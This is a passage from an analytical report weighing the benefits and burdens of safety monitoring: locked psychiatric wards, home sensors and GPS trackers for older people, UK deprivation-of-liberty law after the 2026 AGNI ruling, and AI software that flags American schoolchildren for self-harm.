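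Lampard said before the October hearings that she would make interim recommendations if she found an urgent risk to patients. She doesn't appear to have announced any yet. The Lampard Inquiry's *Updates* page lists further hearings for 2027.

Donnelly told the inquiry that privacy and dignity are on a different scale from self-harm and that people have to judge the balance, so in her view even a perfect study wouldn't decide the matter. The Melbourne committee that quantified the burden of bed alarms shows one way to make this judgment openly. A similar group that included former patients could state how many serious incidents a camera would have to prevent to justify putting it in a bedroom.

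### Do locked wards prevent suicide?

Psychiatric wards have recently added cameras, but they have locked their doors to prevent suicide for much longer. Locked doors keep patients away from roads, railways and high buildings, and they restrict patients' freedom far more than cameras do. If locking doors clearly saved lives, that would support the idea that closer control makes psychiatric patients safer.

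In 2016 Huber and colleagues published a comparison of 21 German psychiatric hospitals, some with locked wards and some with an open-door policy. It covered about 350,000 admissions between 1998 and 2012. Because patients in the two kinds of hospital might differ, the researchers matched them on recorded characteristics such as diagnosis, which left 145,738 cases for the main analysis.

Hospitals with an open-door policy did not have significantly more suicides, suicide attempts or patients who left without permission. The result for suicide is too uncertain to show that locking the doors makes no difference, although many people have taken the findings to mean this. The odds of suicide were 1.33 times as high in the open hospitals, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 2.11, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit from open doors and also with twice the odds of suicide. Suicides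 in hospital are rare enough to leave this much doubt even with so many admissions.

Huber and colleagues also compared individual wards. Patients on open wards had about a third lower odds of attempting suicide than patients on locked ones, and they were less likely to leave without permission. Locked doors may increase these risks for some patients, but staff also send the people they are most worried about to locked wards. Matching accounts only for what is in the records, so it can miss a nurse's well-founded sense that someone is in danger. The comparison between whole hospitals largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which ward staff choose for each patient.

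In a randomized trial in Oslo, published in 2024, Indregard and colleagues assigned 556 patients either to one of two wards with an open-door policy or to one of three that worked as usual. Most were in hospital involuntarily. Staff used coercion, such as forced medication, seclusion or restraint, during 26.5% of stays on the open-door wards and 33.4% of stays on the others. The open-door wards met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority, and violence against staff was no more common there.

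Nobody died by suicide during the trial, but like the oximeter trials, it was too small to show much about such a rare event. With no deaths among the 245 patients on the open-door wards, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, which would be alarming for any hospital.

Together, the German and Norwegian studies give hospitals good reason to doubt that every acute ward needs a locked door. They don't show that a particular patient in acute danger should be free to leave. They also don't test cameras, which, unlike locks, could in principle help staff respond faster.

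The Oslo trial helps answer one of the maker's arguments. Scolding suggested to the statisticians that randomized trials are especially difficult in mental health, because there are fewer beds and some patients can't give informed consent. Donnelly and Christodoulou agreed that there would be challenges but thought a trial of Oxevision could be done by randomly assigning patients, rooms or whole wards. The Oslo researchers had faced the consent problem with very ill patients, and got an exemption from the usual rules so that they could include everyone admitted. A trial of cameras would need more care, since it would have to respect refusals. But trusts that already plan to switch cameras off could do so in a random order, as the Melbourne wards did with bed alarms, and record how often staff visit each patient and how often someone comes to harm.

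## Home sensors and location trackers for older people

An older person who falls at home alone may lie on the floor until a relative notices that they aren't answering the phone. Families, councils and care companies therefore put sensors in older people's homes and give location trackers to people with dementia who might get lost. These devices can help a person keep living at home, but they also let other people follow what that person does all day.

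### What sets off an alert

Most home systems look for a break in routine. *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, a study of older immigrants in subsidized American housing, describes a product called QuietCare. It has a room temperature sensor and sensors on the refrigerator and the bathroom, bedroom and apartment doors. It sends an alert if nobody comes through the bedroom door in the morning, someone stays too long in the bathroom, or nothing moves in the apartment for a set period. A call centre phones the resident first, then the family, and sometimes calls an ambulance if nobody answers.

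Radar can monitor a person more closely. *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes a unit near the bed that sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and detects breathing and heartbeat from tiny changes in the reflections. Other units monitor the bathroom or living room for signs of trouble. Older people may also have a mattress that tracks their sleep or a wristband that measures heart rate and blood pressure. Radar takes no pictures, so it is less intrusive than a bedroom camera, but it can still show relatives how often someone gets up at night.

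The Yicai article describes a case from the city of Wuxi in February 2026. At 1:10 one morning, a radar unit signalled that a woman named Li had left her bed. An operator saw that nobody was near the device and phoned her three times without an answer. At 1:15 the operator called her family, who went to her home and reported at 1:26 that she had slipped in the living room. The operator called an ambulance at 1:29, 19 minutes after the alert. Without the alert, she might have spent the night on the floor. But older people often get out of bed at night, and this one case doesn't show how many of these alerts turn out to be trips to the toilet.

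In a three-month British pilot, 46 of 61 alerts were false, according to *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place*. Participants accepted a few false alarms but found frequent ones intrusive and lost trust in the system.

### Guangzhou's water and power meters

Guangzhou monitors some older residents through their water and electricity meters. Its civil affairs bureau runs the scheme with the water and power companies and gives priority to people who live alone. Software estimates each household's normal use from past readings and sends an alert if use stops for a long time or suddenly rises. A local worker then phones or visits. The scheme uses machine learning, unlike the pressure pads under hospital patients, but people still decide how to respond.

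林 and 乐 describe an alert about a 76-year-old who lived alone and whose water and power use was normally very regular. The meter had recorded two hours of continuous water use. A worker phoned and learned that the resident was staying with relatives. The family went to the home, found a bathroom tap that had not been closed properly, and turned it off. The software had correctly detected something unusual, but the resident had never been in danger.

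Trips away also cause false alerts because utility use stops. The bureau says checking alerts set off by holidays, family visits and short hospital stays takes up neighbourhood workers' time. It sends the result of each check back to the utilities to improve the model. Better software can only partly solve this problem, because an empty flat and a flat where someone has collapsed can produce the same meter reading.

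Suppose 10,000 people join such a scheme. In a year, 50 of them collapse and can't reach a phone, and each person makes two trips without telling anyone. If every collapse and every unreported trip sets off an alert, about one alert in 400 is an emergency. If people reported three out of four trips, about one in 100 would be. An easy way to report trips might therefore help more than a better model.

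Enrollment is voluntary because some residents worry about the data. The burden on those who join is fairly small, since a false alert usually means a phone call. Under the threshold rule, even a rare benefit could justify that burden, and the benefit may be rare. Chen Xu, a sociologist at Wuhan University, told Yicai that meters are less likely than other devices to make people feel watched, but that help may come too late after a heart attack or stroke. The bureau has not said how many people the scheme has reached in time.

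### How monitoring affects a sense of control

The system may bother a person every day, even when there is no emergency. Huang (2026) studied this in three stages in the Chinese cities of Hangzhou and Ningbo, in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care*.

Huang's team first interviewed 15 people aged 60 or over who had used or encountered such services. They valued the alerts, the health monitoring and fewer tiring trips to the doctor. They became more wary when a system moved from displaying information to making judgements and arranging care. One said that "it feels like there are always eyes in the house". The team used these interviews to write the questions for the next two stages.

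The second stage was an experiment with 233 people, whose average age was almost 70. Each read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of a care system. In the low-intensity version, the system mainly recorded and displayed information, and the older person discussed any care with community staff. In the high-intensity version, the system monitored people continuously, generated reminders, warnings and suggestions, and used them to shape later care. Both versions included staff. Participants then rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7.

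| Average rating | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| Feeling that the system decides | 4.13 | 4.43 |
| Feeling watched | 3.95 | 4.27 |

All three differences were statistically significant but modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the low-intensity version would report more autonomy than a random reader of the other version about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the descriptions made no difference.

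Huang estimated that the feeling that the system decides accounted for 0.07 of the 0.40-point drop in autonomy, and the feeling of being watched for 0.08. The model didn't explain the remaining 60% or so. These estimates are less certain than the drop itself because the high-intensity description changed both how much the system watched and how much it decided, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Using four descriptions, one for each combination of light or heavy monitoring and human or automated decisions, would have separated them better.

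The third stage was a survey of 298 people who had used or encountered at least one real service in the past year. Those who thought algorithms played a larger part in their care also reported less autonomy. This time, feeling watched and feeling that the system was deciding for them accounted for about three quarters of the link. People with better digital skills were less inclined to feel that an intensive system was deciding for them, but Huang found no significant evidence that these skills made them feel less watched. The difference between these two results could easily be due to chance. Still, it is plausible that knowing how a sensor works doesn't make people feel less watched.

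Reading about a system for a few minutes is very different from living with one, which people might get used to or come to resent more. The survey covers real experience, but it was conducted at a single time and relied on self-reports. People who already feel powerless may notice every reminder and rate the system as more intensive, which would produce the same link with cause and effect reversed. The survey also lumped together emergency buttons, health monitors and remote consultations. Huang acknowledges most of these limits and suggests that later studies use records of alerts, of how often families intervene, and of what people choose after a recommendation.

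### After the alert

An alert can lead to a cup of tea with a neighbour or to a family argument about moving into a care home, and researchers know little about how often either happens.

In *Renegotiating autonomy and safety*, Detels, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied the daily lives of 21 older adults for more than a year after each had a monitoring system installed. The systems included fall detectors, movement sensors, smoke detectors, emergency buttons and smart mattresses. At first almost everyone was willing to use them. One participant had fallen five times at home in three years. Another's children used to ask their parent not to lock the front door from the inside, in case they needed to get in, but with the system installed they no longer had to worry about this.

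Eight months later, many participants had stopped using part of the system, particularly the mattress. Some found it hot or uncomfortable, which has little to do with autonomy. Others unplugged it because ordinary movement in bed triggered emergency calls to their children in the middle of the night. One participant's trip to the bathroom set off the alarm and a call to their son.

Detels and colleagues identify three ways people responded to being monitored. Some disengaged from the devices, some changed their daily routines to avoid setting off alerts, and others kept using the system mainly to produce data that would satisfy their caregivers. The interviews included too few people to show how common each response is, but all three can mislead anyone who judges the system by its alerts. If a woman stops cooking a dish because the steam sets off the alarm, the number of alerts falls even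 though the system has made her daily life slightly more limited.

*Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) examines three councils in England that use home sensors. In one county, a monitoring team reviews the data and contacts families about urgent alerts and changes in activity. In another, the supplier handles urgent alerts and leaves families to watch for gradual changes. Councils also use sensors for short periods to assess how much care someone needs. The data can work in the person's favour, for example by showing that they manage well at night.

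Wherton and colleagues found little evidence that the sensors made people safer and more independent, although staff and families believed they did. They couldn't get the data they needed for an economic analysis, and they found no quantitative data on long-term outcomes in earlier English work on these systems. A council may know when its software sent an alert but have no record that a daughter responded by telling her father to stop going out.

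*A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities* (Patel and Gunnarsson, 2012) compared two American facilities over 12 months, one with QuietCare and one without. The facility with QuietCare had significantly fewer falls and kept more of its residents. The higher retention could mean that fewer people had to move somewhere with more care, which would be a considerable benefit. But because the study covered only one facility of each kind, a better manager or healthier residents could explain the whole difference. Patel worked for GE Healthcare, which sold the system.

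None of these studies records what happened after individual alerts. To find out whether home monitoring leads to overprotection, researchers would need to record each alert, who responded, and whether the person then went out less, received more visits or moved into a care home. They would also need to compare these outcomes with those of similar people without sensors, because someone who keeps falling may have to move anyway.

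### Trackers for people with dementia

A GPS tracker, which can be worn as a bracelet, sends a person's location to a relative or a monitoring service. It can restrict people if relatives call them home whenever they take an unfamiliar turn. It can also let people go out who would otherwise be kept inside. *A passive positioning alarm used by persons with dementia and their spouses* notes that some relatives lock the outside doors to keep a person with dementia from getting lost.

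The best evidence that trackers make it easier for people to go out comes from interviews with carers. *State-of-the-Art Sensors for Remote Care of People with Dementia during a Pandemic*, a review, cites a study in which carers said they would have had to consider restricting the person's movements without GPS. The people with dementia valued this freedom and didn't feel tracked, perhaps because the carers checked their location only when necessary. The carers' accounts are believable, but they depend on what the carers think they would have done without GPS.

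A small feasibility study, *The use of global positional satellite location in dementia*, reports more mixed results. Seven caregivers hoped GPS would let the person they cared for walk safely alone, and for four of them it did. For others it didn't, for example because the person had become too nervous to go out alone. Two caregivers thought going out alone was unsafe even with a tracker. One man refused the device as an unnecessary intrusion. Another caregiver, who used to drive around looking for a relative who was late home, could now check a computer instead and called it "a big weight off my mind".

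That relief has been hard to measure. *Telecaregiving for Dementia* reviewed ten studies of tracking, many of which reported favourable opinions from both caregivers and the people they cared for. But the three that used validated questionnaires to measure outcomes such as stress and quality of life found no significant effect on caregivers. In another study, most caregivers wanted GPS as a backup to locked doors or supervision, which would leave those restrictions in place.

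Whether a tracker is overprotective therefore depends on what would happen without it. The figures below are invented and use the same scale as the earlier example, in which serious harm counts as a loss of 100.

| Arrangement | Chance of serious harm in a year | Burden | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out alone without a tracker | 4% | 0 | 4 |
| Goes out alone with a tracker | 2% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
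| Stays behind a locked door | 0.5% | 10 | 10.5 |

For this person the tracker is the best choice. If they found it humiliating, its burden might be 3 and the total loss 5. They would then be better off without it, as long as their family still let them go out. If the family would otherwise lock the door, even a humiliating tracker would be a much smaller burden than being kept inside. A tracker helps people find someone who is lost, but it can't protect that person from cars. For someone who no longer notices traffic, having a companion may be the only good way to keep going for walks.

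### What older people, relatives and staff want

Older people in these studies mostly want help in an emergency without losing control of their lives or troubling their children. Several participants told Detels and colleagues that the alarm should sound for them first. One said, "I can call the son myself, right?" The designers had sent every alert to caregivers because an older person might be unable to call for help. That makes sense when someone is unconscious, but participants also described false alarms, when nobody needed to be called.

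People with dementia also tend to see a tracker as something for others. In the interviews for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, they thought a GPS bracelet would be especially useful for people with advanced dementia who lose their way in familiar places. Families are least likely to let these people go out alone, with or without a bracelet. A family caregiver in the same study said that if she had dementia, she would want one so that she could go shopping alone.

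Relatives want to know that someone is all right, especially from far away. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarizes an article by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi, an AI listening device that picks up coughs, toilet flushes and bits of private conversation. When Blum first defended his father's wish to stay at home, a friend replied, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." Blum asked for his father's consent to the monitoring, but the article questions whether a man of that age can fully grasp what he is agreeing to.

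Wherton and colleagues found that English policymakers and managers also hope sensors will get people out of hospital sooner, match care to need and postpone moves into residential care. Care staff have to deal with the extra alarms and explain the devices to residents. In *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, an occupational therapist told residents that a location system would give them more independence, and they answered that they could already go where they wanted. Residents who don't know that the doors are locked are unlikely to see the benefit of a device that opens them.

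The older person's view is easier to miss than that of staff or relatives. Wherton and colleagues interviewed 51 staff and other professionals and 16 relatives or informal carers, but only three people who used the service. A relative's relief is a real benefit, since an exhausted daughter may be unable to keep her mother at home, but the mother is the one who lives with the sensors.

### When supervision becomes a deprivation of liberty

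Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets the state deprive people of their liberty only on specified grounds and under a legal procedure, and gives them the right to challenge the deprivation in court. Among people who lack the capacity to decide where to live, the definition of "deprivation of liberty" therefore determines who gets these safeguards.

In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court ruled that people who lacked the capacity to consent to their care arrangements were deprived of liberty if they were under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave". Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", so the test applied however pleasant the place was. It also applied whether or not the person objected.

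*A Digital Cage is Still a Cage* (Crowther and McGregor, 2022) applied her phrase to care technology and warned that a smart home could lock its doors when someone tried to leave alone or at an unscheduled time. Under the 2014 test, even a simple door sensor could have contributed to a deprivation of liberty if carers used it to bring the person back every time they left.

The test was easy to apply but covered many people. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), a barristers' analysis, officials originally expected about 21,000 requests for authorization under the safeguards for hospitals and care homes in England and Wales. In the year before the court reconsidered the test, there were 365,000.

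The challenge came from Northern Ireland, whose health minister wanted to revise the official code of practice so that people who lacked capacity could still consent to their living arrangements by showing they were content with them. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether this would breach Article 5. On 2 June 2026, seven judges unanimously held that it would not, and overruled *Cheshire West*. Cornerstone Barristers' *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), a note for judges, says the change took effect immediately.

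According to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), courts must now look at the whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers apply them. No single factor decides the matter. In hard cases, judges can ask how close the arrangement comes to confinement in a cell. They also consider how normal the setting is, whether the person objects and, in borderline cases, what the restrictions are for. People who lack capacity can give "valid consent" if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt about how they feel, nobody should infer consent.

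Home monitoring will now seldom count as a deprivation of liberty. The judges called it a "fairly limited" restriction to lock a care home's doors so that residents who can't look after themselves don't wander into the street. For someone living in their own home as they wish, a deprivation of liberty would require something more severe, such as a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion.

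There are good arguments for the new approach. The old test could treat a contented person in an ordinary home as a detainee, and it led to assessments that were themselves intrusive. But the old test also brought in an outsider to check the arrangements. 39 Essex Chambers expects fewer people to have an independent assessment of their best interests, a representative, or legal aid that doesn't depend on their means. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

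Home monitoring makes it harder to judge whether older people are content. Some of the people in the study by Detels and colleagues used their devices mainly to satisfy their caregivers, and an assessor who saw only the data might think they were willing users. Someone who keeps unplugging a sensor may be objecting to it, or may just find it too hot. An assessor should ask the person about the device more than once, without relatives in the room.

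Restrictions that fall short of a deprivation of liberty still need a legal basis. Under the Mental Capacity Act, restraint of a person who lacks capacity must be necessary, proportionate to the risk of harm, and in their best interests. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, which a bathroom sensor threatens more directly than it threatens liberty. Judges have begun to work out what Article 8 requires when nobody has been deprived of liberty, as in an October 2026 case about twin sisters discussed in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026). Most of the lower-court decisions so far depend on their own facts and don't bind other courts, according to the same website's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026).

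Mr Justice Munby's question about making someone safer but miserable also belongs in the best-interests decision. He asked it in a 2007 case. CASCAIDr's *Re MM (an Adult) 2007 EWHC 2003 (Fam)* (2017) explains that the court had to decide whether a woman with schizophrenia and a learning disability should have contact, including sexual contact, with her long-term partner, who had a personality disorder and misused alcohol. The case did not involve sensors or old age, but Munby wrote about elderly people too. In a passage quoted in Edwards Duthie Shamash's *Desert island judgments*, he compared putting their physical safety before everything else to wrapping children in cotton wool. He wanted decision-makers to accept manageable risks for the sake of a person's happiness.

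### Consent designs that researchers could test

With fewer outside checks, it matters more whether older people can control the devices themselves. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Navigating Autonomy and Privacy in Emerging AgeTech*, participants noted that caregivers often give consent and that default settings can steer the choice. IEEE AgeTech, an engineering group, proposes that older people choose which sensors are on and who receives which alerts, with a separate switch for each kind of data. These ideas are mostly sensible but still need trials.

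Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of who receives an alert first by randomly assigning homes to a system that alerts the family at once or to one that gives the resident two minutes to cancel. They could then compare how quickly help arrived after real falls, how many needless calls relatives received, and how many people unplugged their devices. The delay has a drawback, as in Li's case, where five minutes passed before anyone called the family. But if the chance to cancel leads more people to keep the system plugged in, help may still arrive sooner on average.

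A pause button could increase the time a system is in use. Suppose 30 of 100 residents would otherwise unplug their sensors for good, leaving 70% of hours covered. If all 100 kept their sensors because they could pause them, and each paused for two hours a day, coverage would be about 92%. A trial should count falls during pauses, since people may want privacy in the bathroom, where a fall can be serious. It should also compare private pauses with ones that notify the family, because a father who has to explain every pause to his son has little privacy.

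Repeated consent is meant for people whose wishes or memory change. Someone with early dementia may agree to a system and forget about it by the next day. Researchers could return after a month, explain the system again and ask whether the person still wants it. If many people can't say who receives the alerts, or change their minds, their first signatures were poor evidence of informed consent. Crowther and McGregor add that people should be able to refuse without losing any care, and should have an alternative that doesn't involve technology. Without an alternative, a trial would count people as consenting when they had no other choice.

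IEEE AgeTech also suggests a brief cognitive check, with the decision passing to a relative if the person scores too low. This would fit badly with the law in England, where capacity depends on the particular decision. For example, a woman who can't name the month may still know that she doesn't want a microphone in her bedroom.

People in the early stages of dementia could also record what they would accept later. One might agree to a tracker outdoors but refuse any sensor in the bathroom, and name a daughter to receive the alerts. Crowther and McGregor think advance directives might cover such choices, but note that it is unclear how specific they would have to be and that the technology keeps changing. The hardest case is a man who agreed to a tracker three years ago and now pulls it off every morning. His earlier choice deserves weight, but so does his objection now, since he is the one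 wearing it. A study could follow families with and without such a record, and compare how often the person resists the device, how often relatives disagree, and how often the person still goes out for walks.

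## Software that flags children for self-harm

Thousands of American school districts use software that reads what students type and warns adults when a child might be thinking of suicide or violence. Schools monitor almost half of American schoolchildren this way on school devices, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). Schools have reason to want such software, because suicide is the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 14 and many schools have too few counselors to notice who is struggling.

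School monitoring software predicts from a child's words what the child might do next, whereas a bed alarm or bathroom sensor reacts to something a person has already done. The adults who receive the software's warnings may respond with anything from a friendly chat to an arrest.

### What happens to a flag

Gaggle, one of the best-known products, can scan a pupil's school Google or Microsoft account, including emails, documents and calendar entries, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. GoGuardian, which makes a rival called Beacon, collects data from school accounts and from software on school devices. Its early system matched keywords and produced thousands of needless alerts, so the company added AI techniques that it said were more accurate, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018).

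O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this kind of monitoring. Twelve offer it at all hours, wherever the pupil is, and five cover at least some activity on computers or phones that pupils own. Ten say they use AI to flag worrying material. Only six, including GoGuardian, mention a team of people who review the software's alerts. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without such a team, but Gaggle says that trained safety professionals check flagged material before reporting it to schools. A lawsuit alleges that the company outsources this work to contractors.

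The alert, with the pupil's name and the flagged text, then goes to someone at the school, who may talk to the child, phone a parent, refer the child to a counselor or call the police. Outside school hours there may be nobody to make that choice. Gaggle and one other company told customers that they then contact the police themselves "as needed", and many schools automatically send weekend and holiday alerts about suicide to the local police. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities hold people, including children, for a psychiatric examination against their will if they pose a risk to themselves or others.

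### Alerts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee

Companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from public records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press article, analysed more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms set off by homework. Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity and deleted them from the pupils' accounts. Only the pupils who had kept copies could show that the pictures contained no nudity. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

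In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization under the Baker Act, about one for every seven alerts. Lawrence received more than twice as many alerts in ten months, so Polk's officers probably saw only the more serious ones. Some of the children may have been in great danger, but the figures don't show how many were or how they fared afterwards. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

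The same software also scans for threats to others. After friends teased a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee about her tan and called her Mexican, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the school had little discretion to treat the message as a joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

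Milder responses are probably much more common. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in one year, about 10% of the district's enrollment, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. One pupil there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. The pupil was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much". A counselor at another school in the district liked even the less serious alerts because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she didn't know.

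### Children whom an alert reached in time

Many staff believe the software has saved lives. Littleton Public Schools in Colorado lost six pupils to suicide in four years. Then the pandemic kept pupils at home, where teachers couldn't see changes in their behaviour, and online activity became the district's main way of finding those in trouble. The district now employs someone full-time to investigate alerts, as staff explain in EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District’s Warning System* (2025). Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence there.

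Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, heard similar accounts when they interviewed school staff, health care providers, parents and others for a 2023 report. Staff described pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would not have found, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. The researchers concluded that alerts might save lives.

The researchers also heard about alerts that made things worse. One teacher told them of a pupil in a mental health crisis who was suspended instead of seeing a counselor. In an essay for Time, they pointed out that no study had checked how many flagged pupils were really at risk, or how many at-risk pupils the software had missed. CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students* lists the researchers' recommendations, which include asking schools to track what happens to pupils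 after an alert.

The staff who met these children are better placed than an outsider to judge how much danger the children were in. But the staff can't know what would have happened without the alert, and they are less likely to hear about a child who was in danger and typed nothing.

### A rare event in a large district

Even good software will flag many children who are in no danger, because serious self-harm is rare. Suppose a district has 20,000 pupils and, over a school year, the software flags 60% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and 5% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). These numbers are invented, but 5% seems plausible if 10% of pupils in Vancouver had some kind of alert. The results depend heavily on what "at risk" means.

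| Meaning of "at risk" | Pupils at risk | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Pupils flagged for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has seriously considered suicide (20%) | 4,000 | 2,400 | 800 | 1.3 |
| Will seriously harm themselves this year (0.5%) | 100 | 60 | 995 | 18 |
| Will die by suicide this year (0.01%) | 2 | 1.2 | 1,000 | about 830 |

In the middle row, the software flags 1,055 children to find 60, and misses another 40. A flag still raises a child's estimated risk from 0.5% to 5.7%. Whether that is enough to justify the flag depends on what the school does next.

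The risk threshold, c/(rL), depends on the response. As before, let serious harm count as a loss of 100, and suppose that any response prevents one harm in ten. If a talk with a kind counselor is a loss of 0.1 to the child, it is worthwhile above a risk of 1%, and every flagged child should have one. If an involuntary examination is a loss of 3, it is worthwhile only above 30%. Reviewers who cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% without dismissing any real cases would raise the risk among the children still flagged to 23%. The flag alone still wouldn't justify an examination, so someone would have to talk to the child first.

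Officials in Lawrence judged more than a third of alerts worth taking seriously, a much higher share than one in 18. But they may have counted an alert as real because a pupil was unhappy, which is closer to the first row of the table. Unhappy children also deserve attention, but few of them need a police visit at home.

Suicide is also so rare that no single district can tell whether its software works. If one pupil in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, researchers would need about 3.5 million pupils with the software and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction within a year. The industry is large enough for such a study. One company, Bark, covers more than 5 million children, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*. Researchers would need far fewer pupils if they counted suicide attempts as well as deaths,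 and districts about to buy the software could start using it in a random order.

### Does hospitalization help in borderline cases?

Schools that send a child for an involuntary examination assume that hospital is the safe choice when they are in doubt. The best test of that assumption is a study of adults, *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025). It covers 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. All had their first evaluation for involuntary hospitalization at an emergency department between 2014 and 2023. A physician decided whether mental illness made each person a danger to themselves or others, and if so could have them held for up to five days. Physicians hospitalized 78% of the people evaluated.

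Comparing people who were hospitalized with those sent home would be misleading, because physicians try to hospitalize the ones in most danger. Emanuel and colleagues instead used the way emergency departments assign patients. When physicians finish with one patient, they take the most urgent case on the list, so chance largely decides which physician a patient sees. Physicians' hospitalization rates varied widely, from 64% near the low end to 93% near the high end, after adjustment for hospital and shift.

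Suppose a lenient physician and a strict one each see 1,000 such patients. The two groups should be about equally ill, but the strict physician hospitalizes 290 more. If three more of the strict physician's patients die, the extra hospitalizations must have caused those deaths, raising the risk of death by 3/290, or about one percentage point. The method measures the effect only for people whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would not. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that 43% of those evaluated were in this group.

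| Within three months, judgement-call cases | If sent home | If hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Hospitalization nearly doubled both harms it is meant to prevent. An ordinary comparison of the same patients showed no significant effect on either, perhaps because hospitalization protects some people and harms others.

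The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the strict physicians did not happen to see sicker patients. The data support this, because patients' recorded characteristics predicted whether they were hospitalized but not which kind of physician they saw. Another is that a physician's strictness affects patients only through the decision to hospitalize. Nobody can test that directly, but it is plausible because different doctors treat the patients on the ward.

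Part of the harm may come from the disruption to people's lives. Hospitalization reduced earnings by $1,128 in the next quarter, mainly among patients with longer stays. The drop equaled 19% of what employed patients had been earning. Hospitalization also increased homeless shelter use among people who had not been to a shelter in the previous year. It didn't noticeably increase patients' use of outpatient care or medication afterwards.

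In the threshold formula, r was negative for these patients, so no level of risk would justify hospitalization, even if the loss of liberty were given no weight. This case differs from a fall alarm with a small benefit and an uncounted burden because the county could have discovered the problem by tracking the harms it was trying to prevent.

The findings do not show that hospitalization harms people whom every physician would admit. Allegheny County hospitalizes an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, so its borderline patients may be less ill than those elsewhere. The study excludes anyone under 18 because parents help decide in those cases and the physician's habits matter less. A 13-year-old has no job to lose or rent to pay, but might lose trust in the adults who called the police. It is unknown whether the effect is smaller or larger for children. This question is more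 pressing because software that flags children nobody was worried about will probably bring in many borderline cases.

### Privacy and consent at school

O'Daffer and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that most parents, teachers and school administrators support monitoring to detect risks of self-harm or violence, while pupils' views are mixed. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* cites a survey in which nearly 90% of teachers said their school had tracked pupils' activity on school or personal devices in 2021–22. Parents who support monitoring for these risks may not know how many alerts concern homework, so they may not support every way a school uses the software.

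Families often have little choice about monitoring. The RAND researchers found that many districts require consent to it as a condition of using a school computer. A family that refuses has to buy its own computer, so poorer children face more surveillance. The pupils' own assent plays little part, and many know only vaguely what the software can monitor.

Monitoring can also expose what a child has told nobody. Alerts have revealed pupils' sexuality to school officials. According to Newsday, reporters from the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* who requested records about school surveillance were accidentally sent almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, which anyone with the link could read without a password. A pupil who knows this can happen may decide not to write about feeling suicidal.

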